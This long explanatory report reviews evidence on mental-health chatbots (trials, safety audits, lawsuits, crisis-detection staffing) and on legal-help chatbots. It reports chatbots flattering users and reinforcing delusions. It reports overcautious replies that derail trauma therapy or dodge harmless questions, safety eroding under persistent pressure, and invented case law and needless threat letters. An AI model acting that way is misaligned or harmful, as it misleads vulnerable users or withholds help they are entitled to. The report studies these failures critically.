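A few chatbots are therapy products. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot on material they developed from established psychotherapy methods. The company Slingshot AI trained Ash partly on psychotherapy records with identifying details removed. Both products check for signs of suicide risk and respond with crisis contacts. Many people also use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, as therapists. Stamatis and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of people with mental health conditions said they had turned to a language model for help.

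Most of the encouraging trials tested therapy products, while most of the lawsuits concern general chatbots, so readers can infer little about ChatGPT from a good result for Therabot. This difference doesn't prove that therapy products are safer, since far more people use general chatbots and trials choose their participants.

A chatbot built for therapy can still be bad at it. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) describes two early Dartmouth attempts that the researchers called "dramatic failures". The first produced messages that sounded despairing and suicidal, and the second kept blaming users' problems on their parents.

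### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average they sent 260 messages and spent just over six hours on it.

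According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Users at risk of an eating disorder had 19% fewer concerns about their weight and body image. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list.

The percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they make the chatbot look more effective than it was. Suppose (with invented numbers) that users' average depression score falls from 16 to 8, while the average for people on the waiting list falls from 16 to 12. The users' score has fallen by 50%, but half of that drop would probably have happened without the chatbot, because people tend to sign up for help when they feel worst.

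Comparing users with a waiting list accounts for this natural recovery, but it can't show that the chatbot's conversation made the difference. The users knew they were getting the treatment and probably expected to feel better, and they had a daily reminder to think about how they were. The people waiting had none of this, and some may have put off looking for other help because they knew their turn was coming. A diary app or a weekly call from a volunteer might have helped as much. Heinz and colleagues accept that the next trial should compare Therabot with an active alternative.

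Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, said the results were comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. No therapist treated anyone in the trial, so he was comparing Therabot's users with different patients in other studies. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist, which shows they liked it and felt understood.

The researchers also checked the users' conversations with the software, and staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Corrections were rare, at roughly one for every 2,000 of the 27,000 or so messages users sent. But 15 safety interventions among 106 people is a high rate, at which a service with 100,000 users would need about 14,000. Michael Heinz, the first author, told Dartmouth that no such system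 "is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

### Comparisons with therapists, workbooks and ChatGPT

*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026) reports an Israeli trial in which 995 university students got 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a place on a waiting list. According to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, students who used Kai ended up 2.17 points less anxious than those in group therapy and 2.15 points less anxious than those on the waiting list. Kai and group therapy had similar results for depression.

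The two anxiety figures are almost identical, so group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did, and Kai outperformed a human treatment that wasn't working. Perhaps anxious students dislike talking in front of a group. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which covers a similar three-way comparison among young adults, reports the same weakness in group therapy. Of those who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 56.5% of the chatbot group and 10.4% of the therapy group no longer had them afterwards.

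Anat Shoshani, who led the Kai study, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai (ConsultantLive, 2026). The students reported their own symptoms, and the trial's ISRCTN registration describes their distress as mild to moderate. According to The Washington Times (2026), Kai made no significant difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The registration also lists a planned second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which would be a much harder test.

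Purpose-built chatbots look less impressive when compared with low-cost alternatives. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot group did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences could be due to chance. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), an even smaller trial with 45 students, compared a purpose-built mindfulness chatbot with a general one and a plain web page. Students used the purpose-built chatbot most regularly, but the three groups differed less in how they felt at the end.

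McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, tested Limbic Care, an app that offers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured method for changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. The 540 participants got either the app or digital CBT workbooks. App users came back 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long, but after six weeks they had improved no more than workbook users. Limbic makes the app and ran the trial, so the lack of extra improvement goes against its own interest. The finding also casts doubt on the many studies that treat time spent with a chatbot as a sign of success.

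Limbic's other comparison measured how well therapists and chatbots conducted sessions. In Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, 227 people each had a session with a licensed CBT therapist, a general language model or the same kind of model with Limbic's software added. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that they rated the models with Limbic's software above the human therapists. That is impressive as a test of technique, but a client may not get better even after a well-conducted session.

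*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials on depression with 1,301 participants and found a modest average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, which means a typical chatbot user ended up better off than about 66% of the comparison group. Eight trials on anxiety showed no benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the Kai result. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, cite an earlier analysis of 18 trials in which the gains had faded three months later.

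Averages also hide the people a chatbot doesn't help. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used Ash. Their depression and anxiety fell substantially on average, but 57.2% did not respond to the chatbot. The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors work for Slingshot AI.

For someone with mild or moderate depression, a therapy chatbot is probably better than just waiting, at least for a few weeks. There is little evidence that it is better than a good workbook, though more people may keep using the chatbot. None of these trials provides much evidence about people in acute danger.

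### How a supportive conversation goes wrong

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are signalling to each other with their porch lights. The chatbot replies that this must be frightening and offers to help him keep a log. A week later he has four pages of times and dates, which he takes as proof. The replies were kind and contained nothing false, but together they helped him build up a delusion. A therapist would try to acknowledge his fear without accepting his explanation for it.

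In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) tested several models and found replies that encouraged delusional thinking. The models also expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Bigger and newer models did no better than smaller, older ones. All the models tested are now out of date, but the finding is a reason not to assume that general progress in AI will fix the problem.

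Danger can also build up too slowly for any single message to reveal it. Suppose a man mentions that he isn't sleeping, twenty messages later that he has found a new home for his dog, and later still that his sister will soon have less to worry about. A program that checks one message at a time could judge all three safe. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, point out that most existing safeguards either work this way or show a warning without changing how the chatbot responds. Models can also become less cautious as a conversation gets longer. Suhas and colleagues cite a test of 27 models on medical conversations in which users kept pushing for unsafe answers, and median safety scores fell from 9.5 to 5.0.

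A chatbot can help a client only while he is using it, so it can remind him of the crisis line's number only if he opens the app again. A counsellor who is worried about him can ring him the next morning, ask whether he called the line and, if necessary, send someone to his door.

Dependence is harder to study because it may take months to develop. Jacobson was surprised that Therabot's users would "almost treat the software like a friend", and they wrote more at bad times, such as the middle of the night. Such a habit might displace friends, but Hull and colleagues found that users of Ash reported less loneliness and more social contact over time. Their study had no comparison group, so it's hard to know why. A company that earns more when people keep talking has little reason to find out when they should stop.

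### Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, closed its telephone helpline and kept a chatbot called Tessa. Within weeks, users reported that Tessa was giving them weight-loss tips, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took it offline.

Tessa originally gave fixed replies written by experts, and a randomised trial found that it reduced women's worries about weight and shape. The company running it later added a feature that could generate new answers. The trial had tested only the earlier version, so its findings might not hold for the one people were using. The same problem could arise with any therapy chatbot whose maker replaces the underlying model after a trial, as makers often do.

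### When caution gets in the way of treatment

Companies have responded to such failures by training models to be more careful. Suhas and colleagues argue that this caution can damage therapy. They tested four models on 250 scenes from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which the patient relives a memory in detail with a therapist's support. The distress is part of the treatment, because the patient learns that she can bear it.

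In one scene, a woman described sitting frozen in her car after a crash, facing oncoming traffic. A therapist following the method would have asked her only to rate her distress on a numerical scale. Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told her she was safe and should focus on her breathing, and Gemini also referred her to a crisis line. In another scene, a patient recalled being taken hostage, and Gemini advised following police instructions and finding a secure place, as though the hostage-taking were still happening.

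Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, which is what a satisfaction survey would detect. But in the highest-risk scenes, raters judged the replies from three of the models therapeutically appropriate in only 22% to 33% of ratings. For the fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 72%.

Caution is warranted because only six scenes were in the highest-risk group, and the raters were other language models that often disagreed about what was appropriate. The study also can't show that safety training caused the problem, because it compared four finished models. Sonnet has had safety training too, but it accounted for only 2 of the 274 replies that the raters criticised for adding crisis contacts, so the fault seems avoidable.

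A bigger question is whether a chatbot should carry out this treatment at all. If a stranger types that she is frozen in her car and can hear horns, a general chatbot can't reliably tell whether she is describing a memory or something happening now. Trying to calm her is sensible when no clinician is there to deal with the consequences. The finding matters most for therapy products, whose makers know what treatment the client has signed up for. They can't expect a cautious general model to deliver that treatment just because they have given it a therapist's manner.

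### Safety tests and who ran them

Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with six general models. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. In one test, they repeatedly gave each model 30 risky prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and a separate language model judged whether the replies were potentially harmful. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
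|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 40% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 35% | 4% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 8% | 10% |

OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and only partly recovered with GPT-5.2, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Nearly every model had an almost perfect score on two other tests, one made up of blatantly unsafe requests and the other of attempts to persuade the model over several messages, for example by claiming an academic purpose. The researchers tested the models without the extra safeguards that companies add to their apps. Ash also avoided direct answers to many harmless questions about suicide, such as requests for statistics, which a client could find frustrating.

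The same team then looked at 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. A language model searched them for signs of suicide or self-harm, and psychologists read the flagged conversations that Ash's separate risk detector had missed. They confirmed 80 missed cases, and in 77 of them the chatbot itself had given crisis contacts. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had agreed to contact another person but didn't get a crisis number until two sessions later.

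This is much better evidence than a set of invented prompts. But the users had all agreed to share their data and may differ from those who refused. The study also counts a case as a success once the crisis contacts appear on the screen and doesn't record whether anyone used them.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a different safety check, VERA-MH. The researchers and the six clinicians who did the rating all worked for Spring Health, a mental health company. The researchers simulated 90 conversations between invented users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians rated five aspects of each conversation, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Of their ratings, 30.7% were best practice and 23.9% were "High Potential for Harm".

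An automated judge using the same rules found that the chatbot's most common serious failing was not checking properly whether the user was thinking of suicide or was currently unsafe, which a counsellor would ask first. This happened in half of the 90 conversations. The chatbot shared information about possible methods in only 2.

The clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, and when they did, the most common split was between ratings of best practice and high potential for harm. Such disagreement over the same reply is a reason for some suspicion of any single safety score for a chatbot. The study pooled its main results across the three models and had only 30 conversations with each, so it can't show whether the newer ones are safer.

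### Deaths and lawsuits

In 2024 a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, died by suicide. Suhas and colleagues write that one of its chatbots was "implicated" in his death, and legal action followed. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

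On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to protect children and other vulnerable users. They claim OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* adds an allegation that ChatGPT encouraged unhealthy relationships.

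The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect and that the company had added protections for younger users, such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks. No court has yet ruled on whether the states' claims are true.

The lawsuits could establish what ChatGPT wrote to particular people, because records of the conversations may survive, but it will be harder to show what would have happened otherwise. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week write to ChatGPT in ways that indicate a suicide plan or intent. Among so many people, some will die whatever the chatbot writes, and others may be alive because a reply helped. A count of deaths among users can't show how many the chatbot contributed to or prevented, though a single transcript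 may still show a reply that no competent counsellor would have given.

Some legislatures are acting before the courts do. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports on a law that, from 1 January 2027, bars companion chatbots from flattering children, encouraging them to keep secrets or suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with feelings. Unlike the state laws on AI in psychotherapy, this one applies to how a chatbot talks, whether or not its maker calls it therapy. One policy analyst warned that the wording is vague, and it may be hard to tell ordinary friendliness from flattery.

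### Finding the people in danger

How well escalation to a counsellor works depends on how rare dangerous conversations are. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day and 1% (100) involve someone in crisis. Its detector flags 90% of the crises and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations.

The detector finds 90 people in crisis and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 people who are not in crisis. The counsellors therefore get 585 flags, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are real. This happens even though the detector isn't especially bad, because people who are not in crisis outnumber those who are by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

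If a real crisis takes a counsellor 45 minutes and a false alarm takes 10, handling the day's flags takes 150 hours. This requires 20 counsellors a day, or 28 employees on five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. They would spend more than half their time on false alarms. But if counsellors held every conversation themselves, at 20 conversations a shift, the service would need 500 counsellors a day. Even a mediocre detector saves so much labour that a manager might be tempted to overlook the 10 people it misses.

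The service can cut false alarms by making the detector stricter, or by having a second, slower program check each flag. The last two rows of the table use invented but plausible figures.

| Arrangement | Crises flagged | Crises missed | False alarms | Flags that are real | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 150 |
| Stricter detector | 80 | 20 | 248 | 24% | 101 |
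| Original detector with second check | 86 | 14 | 99 | 46% | 81 |

The stricter detector saves 49 hours of work a day but misses 10 more people in crisis. The second check saves more time and misses fewer of them. Both may also help the counsellors stay alert. People who find that five out of six flags are false tend to start skimming, as benefits staff do with a program that is nearly always right.

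Something similar happened at Slingshot AI. In the first half of its audit, psychologists reviewed any undetected conversation that the searching model had flagged in at least one of four attempts. There were more false alarms than they could keep up with, so for the second half the company required three flags out of four. It had some evidence that this was safe, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags turned out to involve a user at risk who got no crisis contacts.

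Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations from the 20,000, without knowing which ones the model had flagged. Six of them (1%) involved suicide or self-harm. At the stricter setting, the model flagged 11, including all six. About 55% of its flags were correct, a far higher share than in the invented service. But six cases are a small sample, and the model's true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

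A larger share of a detector's flags can be false in real use than in a test, because fewer conversations involve a risk of harm. Areias and colleagues, who work for the health company Sword Health, built a detector that reads the earlier messages as well as the latest one. It caught 92% of the simulated conversations with a risk of harm and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. About three quarters of the test conversations contained such a risk. At the invented service, where only 1% do, the same rates would produce 92 real flags and 1,485 false ones, so 6% of the flags would be real. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to recognise as safe than those in the test, so the actual share might be higher.

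When the system confirmed a risk, it also told the chatbot what to ask and which contacts to offer. Psychologists judged that GPT-5 then responded properly about 88% of the time, compared with 63% without the system. The smaller Qwen model improved from 28% to 87%. Much of a chatbot's safety may therefore depend on what its maker builds around the model.

No escalation line could handle the volume of people from ChatGPT. Even with no false alarms, OpenAI would need about 24,000 full-time counsellors to spend 45 minutes with each of the 1.2 million people a week, while showing a phone number on the screen costs almost nothing.

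### Designs that keep a clinician

Therabot's researchers checked the conversations themselves, which is the most protective arrangement and the most expensive. The 106 users produced about 650 hours of chat. Staff could do the same checking for a small clinic but not for a national service.

Kai uses an on-call team instead. EurekAlert! reports that when the platform detects acute distress, it alerts human staff, who are available at all hours. The client reaches a person without having to ring anyone, which would suit the man at 3 a.m. who isn't sure he is ill enough to call. But if the software misses a crisis, it doesn't alert the team.

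Ash's detector shows a banner with crisis contacts and places the chatbot under closer monitoring for up to five exchanges. This can be done for any number of clients, but they still have to contact a crisis service themselves, and some of those in most danger won't do so.

Other services give the chatbot to people who already have a therapist. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied patients who used Limbic Care between sessions in England's public therapy service. According to Silicon Canals' *First Real-World Multisite Study Shows GenAI-Powered Mental Health Treatment Outperforms Standard*, a company press release, these patients attended 42% more sessions than patients without it. Patients who used it more also benefited more, though that may be because motivated patients are more likely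 both to use an app and to get better. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, piloted a similar arrangement with group therapy for students. In both cases a therapist will see the client again the next week and can ask how they are. But this arrangement doesn't help people who can't get a therapist, and they are the main reason for having chatbots.

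A clinician can also check what the software writes before the client sees it. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) report a trial with 263 adults in which psychologists did this with the AI's feedback on participants' exercises. Some participants were told the wrong source, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of believing that a person had written it. Prior review suits weekly written feedback, where a delay of a few hours does no harm, but it is no use in a live conversation at night.

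The software can also advise a human helper, who still talks to the client. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for peer workers, who use their own experience of mental illness or addiction to support others. It suggests goals, questions to ask and local services, most of them from a list of more than 1,300 services that the organisation's workers had vetted. It also checks eligibility for benefits with fixed formulas, because a language model might get the rules wrong. Vetted services made up 92% of its suggestions, compared with 48% for an ordinary language model. But on a housing problem, for which the list had few services, experts found the ordinary model's suggestions more useful. The study included only 15 peer workers and 6 clients, and a worker who relies on the list could still fail to mention services missing from it.

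A chatbot backed by clinic staff might work best for the man at 3 a.m. His doctor has already referred him for counselling, so a clinic has his name and phone number. The clinic could offer him a therapy chatbot while he waits, have on-call staff answer its alerts, and ring him once a week even if there has been no alert. The weekly call would catch some of the crises that the detector misses. But the clinic would then know who he is and could see when he is in trouble, and he may have chosen a chatbot because he wanted nobody to know. The clinic should tell him before he starts what its staff will read and when they will call, even if that leads some people to say less or to use ChatGPT instead.

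## Legal help by chatbot without a lawyer

A tenant who asks a chatbot about his eviction can't tell whether the answer is right, and he may not find out until the court has ruled against him. This makes legal chatbots harder for users to judge than counselling chatbots, whose users can at least say whether they feel better.

### From screening to representation

An advice charity first screens people to decide whom it can help. It may then give them general information about the law, advise them on their own cases, draft letters or court papers, or represent them in negotiations and in court. Chatbots now attempt all of these tasks except speaking in court.

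When a screening program wrongly refuses a tenant, the mistake is the hardest kind to discover, because no lawyer ever sees the case and the charity's records list the tenant as one more ineligible applicant. If the program wrongly accepts someone, a lawyer will notice at the first meeting.

Screening rules also change. *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025) describes a free eviction-defence scheme that turned away 327 tenants because a rent assistance programme had already approved them. The scheme dropped this rule when the rent programme stopped taking applications in August 2022. Screening software that still applied the old rule in September would have refused tenants who had become eligible. A charity could catch such errors by having a lawyer recheck a random sample of refusals.

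In later tasks, the worst errors often involve deadlines. A tenant who misses a court deadline can lose his home, and an immigrant who misses one may face deportation with no way to undo it.

In the United States, anyone may give legal information, such as explaining what an eviction notice is, but generally only a licensed lawyer may give advice that applies the law to a particular person's situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule against the "unauthorized practice of law" is meant to protect the public from incompetent advisers. It also protects lawyers from competition, and lawyers complain about breaches more often than consumers do.

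Courts have not settled whether a chatbot can break the rule against practising law without a licence. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

### Who asks chatbots about the law

The best evidence on users comes from a survey of 3,287 people in the UK by JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. They ran it in December 2025 and January 2026 and announced the results in September. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 respondents had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16%) had asked a chatbot about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

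Seventy-seven users shared their conversations. They most often asked about their rights and options in disputes over faulty goods, housing, work, debt or family matters. They also had chatbots draft complaints, translate legal language and check on their own lawyers. One person wanted a solicitor's email explained in "normal person language". JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes another who asked what to do about a landlord claiming the whole deposit.

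Only 6% of the chatbot users, or about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. This weakens the common view that chatbot users had no other help, but their other sources included friends and search engines, which can't always correct a chatbot's mistakes. Chatbot users were less likely than others to consult a solicitor (34% compared with 45%), but somewhat more likely to use Citizens Advice or a legal helpline.

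The survey ran online, so it missed people who don't use the internet. The 77 conversations are only those that people were willing to share, and the researchers have not yet assessed the chatbots' replies.

### A tenant's question about his deadline

A few invented details show how a chatbot could give the tenant with the eviction notice a deadline that is a week too late.

One tenant's state allows five working days to reply to court papers, starting the day after someone delivers them. A process server left the papers with his flatmate on Monday the 2nd, so his reply is due on Monday the 9th. He told a chatbot that the papers came on Monday but not where he lived. It applied the neighbouring state's limit of ten working days and told him he had until Monday the 16th.

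He might have missed the deadline even if he had named the state. He didn't find the papers until Thursday the 5th, and if he had given that date, counting five working days from it would have led to Thursday the 12th, which was also too late.

A lawyer would ask some questions before answering his.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Where is your home? | The deadline depends on the state, and some courts want the tenant at a hearing rather than a written reply. |
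| What does the heading on the papers say? | A landlord's notice may be only a warning before a court case, while a summons starts the court's clock. |
| Who took the papers, and on what day? | The clock may start when the flatmate took them. |
| What reason does the landlord give? | A defence to a claim for rent differs from a defence to a complaint about noise. |
| How much do you owe, and could anyone help you pay it? | Paying the arrears may end the case. |
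| Is anything seriously wrong with the flat? | In many places, disrepair can be a defence or reduce the rent owed. |
| Do you want to stay, or do you need time to move? | A tenant who wants to leave may do better to negotiate a date. |

One answer won't fit everyone, partly because landlords have different reasons for seeking eviction. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* summarises a study of Massachusetts eviction cases, of which 60% were about unpaid rent and 27% about the tenant's conduct.

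The tenant asked only about the deadline because he didn't know that anything else mattered. Many people leave out relevant facts. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analysed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people put to GPT-4 through a Czech legal service, and 70% contained no facts of the case. About 65% were requests for information rather than advice, so some may not have needed facts. But someone who asks how long tenants have to reply usually wants to know their own deadline.

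A chatbot could ask every question in the table. But when Escher and colleagues had lawyers review chatbot conversations, the lawyers found that the models repeatedly failed to ask for essential facts. Some models guess instead. When a user asked whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counted as resigning, GPT-5.5 Pro began by assuming that the user was in California. It stated the assumption, so a user in Texas could correct it.

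### Invented law and agreeable answers

A language model can give a wrong deadline or invent a court judgment with a plausible name, year and quotation, and these errors look just like correct information. A lawyer can look up the judgment in a legal database, but a tenant may not know that such databases exist. Escher and colleagues cite research in which lay users often either didn't check the answer elsewhere or asked another chatbot, which may repeat the mistake.

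Citing too many real authorities can also do harm. HCR Law's *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* (2026) describes a man who represented himself in a UK employment appeal and submitted a 300-page argument written by ChatGPT. He hadn't checked it and suggested the other side find any errors. The tribunal, which recommends 5 to 15 pages, called this "entirely unacceptable". HCR Law sells legal advice, so it has an interest in such warnings, but the tribunal's reaction is a matter of record.

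Chatbots can also confirm a client's mistaken beliefs. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how an early version of Beagle Plus, a legal information chatbot for British Columbia, confirmed the common but false belief there that private car sales are always final. A buyer who accepted this might give up a good claim. Users who want comfort as well as legal help, as some in the JUSTICE survey did, may be especially likely to have their beliefs confirmed.

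In other cases the chatbot encourages people to threaten legal action. *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, by the legal charity Georgia Appleseed, describes a mother whose young son had been suspended from school for ten days for fighting. ChatGPT told her that the school had probably broken federal law by failing to test him for a learning disability, since he showed signs of ADHD. It then drafted a letter threatening legal action. But she had never asked for an evaluation, and nothing she described pointed to a disability that the school should have noticed. She rang the charity instead of sending the letter, and her son was back at school the following week.

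### What happened when lawyers checked the answers

After several such calls, Georgia Appleseed asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four detailed questions based on real parents' conversations. A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model rated the 12 answers without being told which chatbot wrote each one.

Raters flagged five of the 12 as potentially harmful, meaning that a parent who followed the advice could miss a deadline, give up a right or weaken her position. All three chatbots wrote clearly and explained federal education law reasonably well, but they rarely mentioned Georgia's statutes, hearing procedures or local sources of help. One correctly cited a Georgia bill on foster children that legislators had passed only weeks before.

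ChatGPT received three of the five flags, but each chatbot gave only four answers, too few to show which is safest. The charity also runs its own chatbot, Seedmore, so it had some interest in finding fault with the others. Even so, the test revealed a weakness that also matters for tenants, because eviction law varies by state too.

Escher and colleagues tested more models but paid less attention to the quality of the replies. They took 65 court cases in which someone without a licence had given legal help, turned each into a three-message conversation, and gave these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Fifty-eight percent of the replies contained what the courts had counted as legal advice or drafting, and newer models gave more of it. The figure does not show how often real users get legal advice, because the messages were written to ask for it. It also does not measure bad advice,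 since a correct and careful answer would count too.

The models suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81% of replies, but 22 of the 23 did so less often after the first message, typically by about 13 percentage points. A tenant who gets this suggestion at first may therefore not see it again when he asks for help with his court papers.

Four lawyers then read ten conversations each and found advice that was incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous. In immigration cases, for instance, chatbots offered muddled options, some of which could have drawn the attention of officials seeking to deport the client. The lawyers could see the researchers' labels beside the text, which may have influenced them, but they were checking the advice against law they practise.

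Giving a model the right statutes to search doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three research tools that search state laws before answering. They asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months compiling.

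| Tool | Correct answers | Provisions found, out of those in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% |
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 100% |

Westlaw AI answered yes far too often. When asked whether Alaska could deduct food-benefit debts from unemployment payments, it wrongly answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI erred the other way, missing about seven in ten of the provisions. An adviser who trusted it might tell a jobseeker that his state didn't offer a programme when it did.

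Some of the researchers helped to develop STARA, which did best. When they rechecked its apparent errors, many turned out to be omissions by the government's attorneys, and its accuracy rose to 92%. They didn't recheck the commercial tools in the same way, so the true accuracy of those tools may be somewhat higher too. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, which forced the researchers to shorten the background they gave it.

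Lawyers are the main users of these tools and can look up the statute. This protects them only partly, since even trained caseworkers often accept a chatbot's wrong suggestions. A tenant using a general chatbot has even less protection.

### Assistants built by courts and charities

Alaska's court system tried to build a safer chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), for people dealing with a dead relative's property. The project was supposed to take three months but took well over a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026).

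The team told AVA to use only the court's own documents, but it still made things up. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Early versions also offered condolences, which annoyed test users, so the developers removed them.

The computing cost only about 11 cents for 20 questions under one arrangement, and most of the effort went into checking. Staff wrote 91 test questions and had people judge each answer, but this took so long that they cut the list to 16, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). The shorter list gives much weaker assurance, because a chatbot that answers 15 randomly chosen questions correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 18%, whereas with 91 correct answers the limit would be about 3%. The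 team partly made up for this by including questions that AVA had previously got wrong. It will also have to repeat the tests whenever it changes the underlying model.

The court had hoped that AVA would listen to someone's situation and guide them, as the staff on its family law helpline do. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system, told NBC News that the team was no longer confident a chatbot could do this. The version launched in January 2026 explains probate procedure and identifies forms. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it doesn't give advice, review documents or answer questions about other kinds of case, and each answer links to the court pages it came from, which users are told to check. A tool this narrow leaves users to work out how the rules apply to them, but it has fewer opportunities to mislead them.

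Beagle Plus's accuracy reportedly rose from 70% with an older model to 90% with GPT-4, then to 99% after developers refined its searches, filtered its replies and added checks by lawyers. These figures are difficult to compare with those for other tools without knowing how hard the test questions were.

Audits of real use are more informative. Legal Aid of North Carolina put a chatbot called LIA on its website and gave data from the chatbot's first six months to Duke University law professor Keith Porcaro and his students for an audit. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that the charity used their recommendations to improve LIA and let them publish the audit so others could learn from it.

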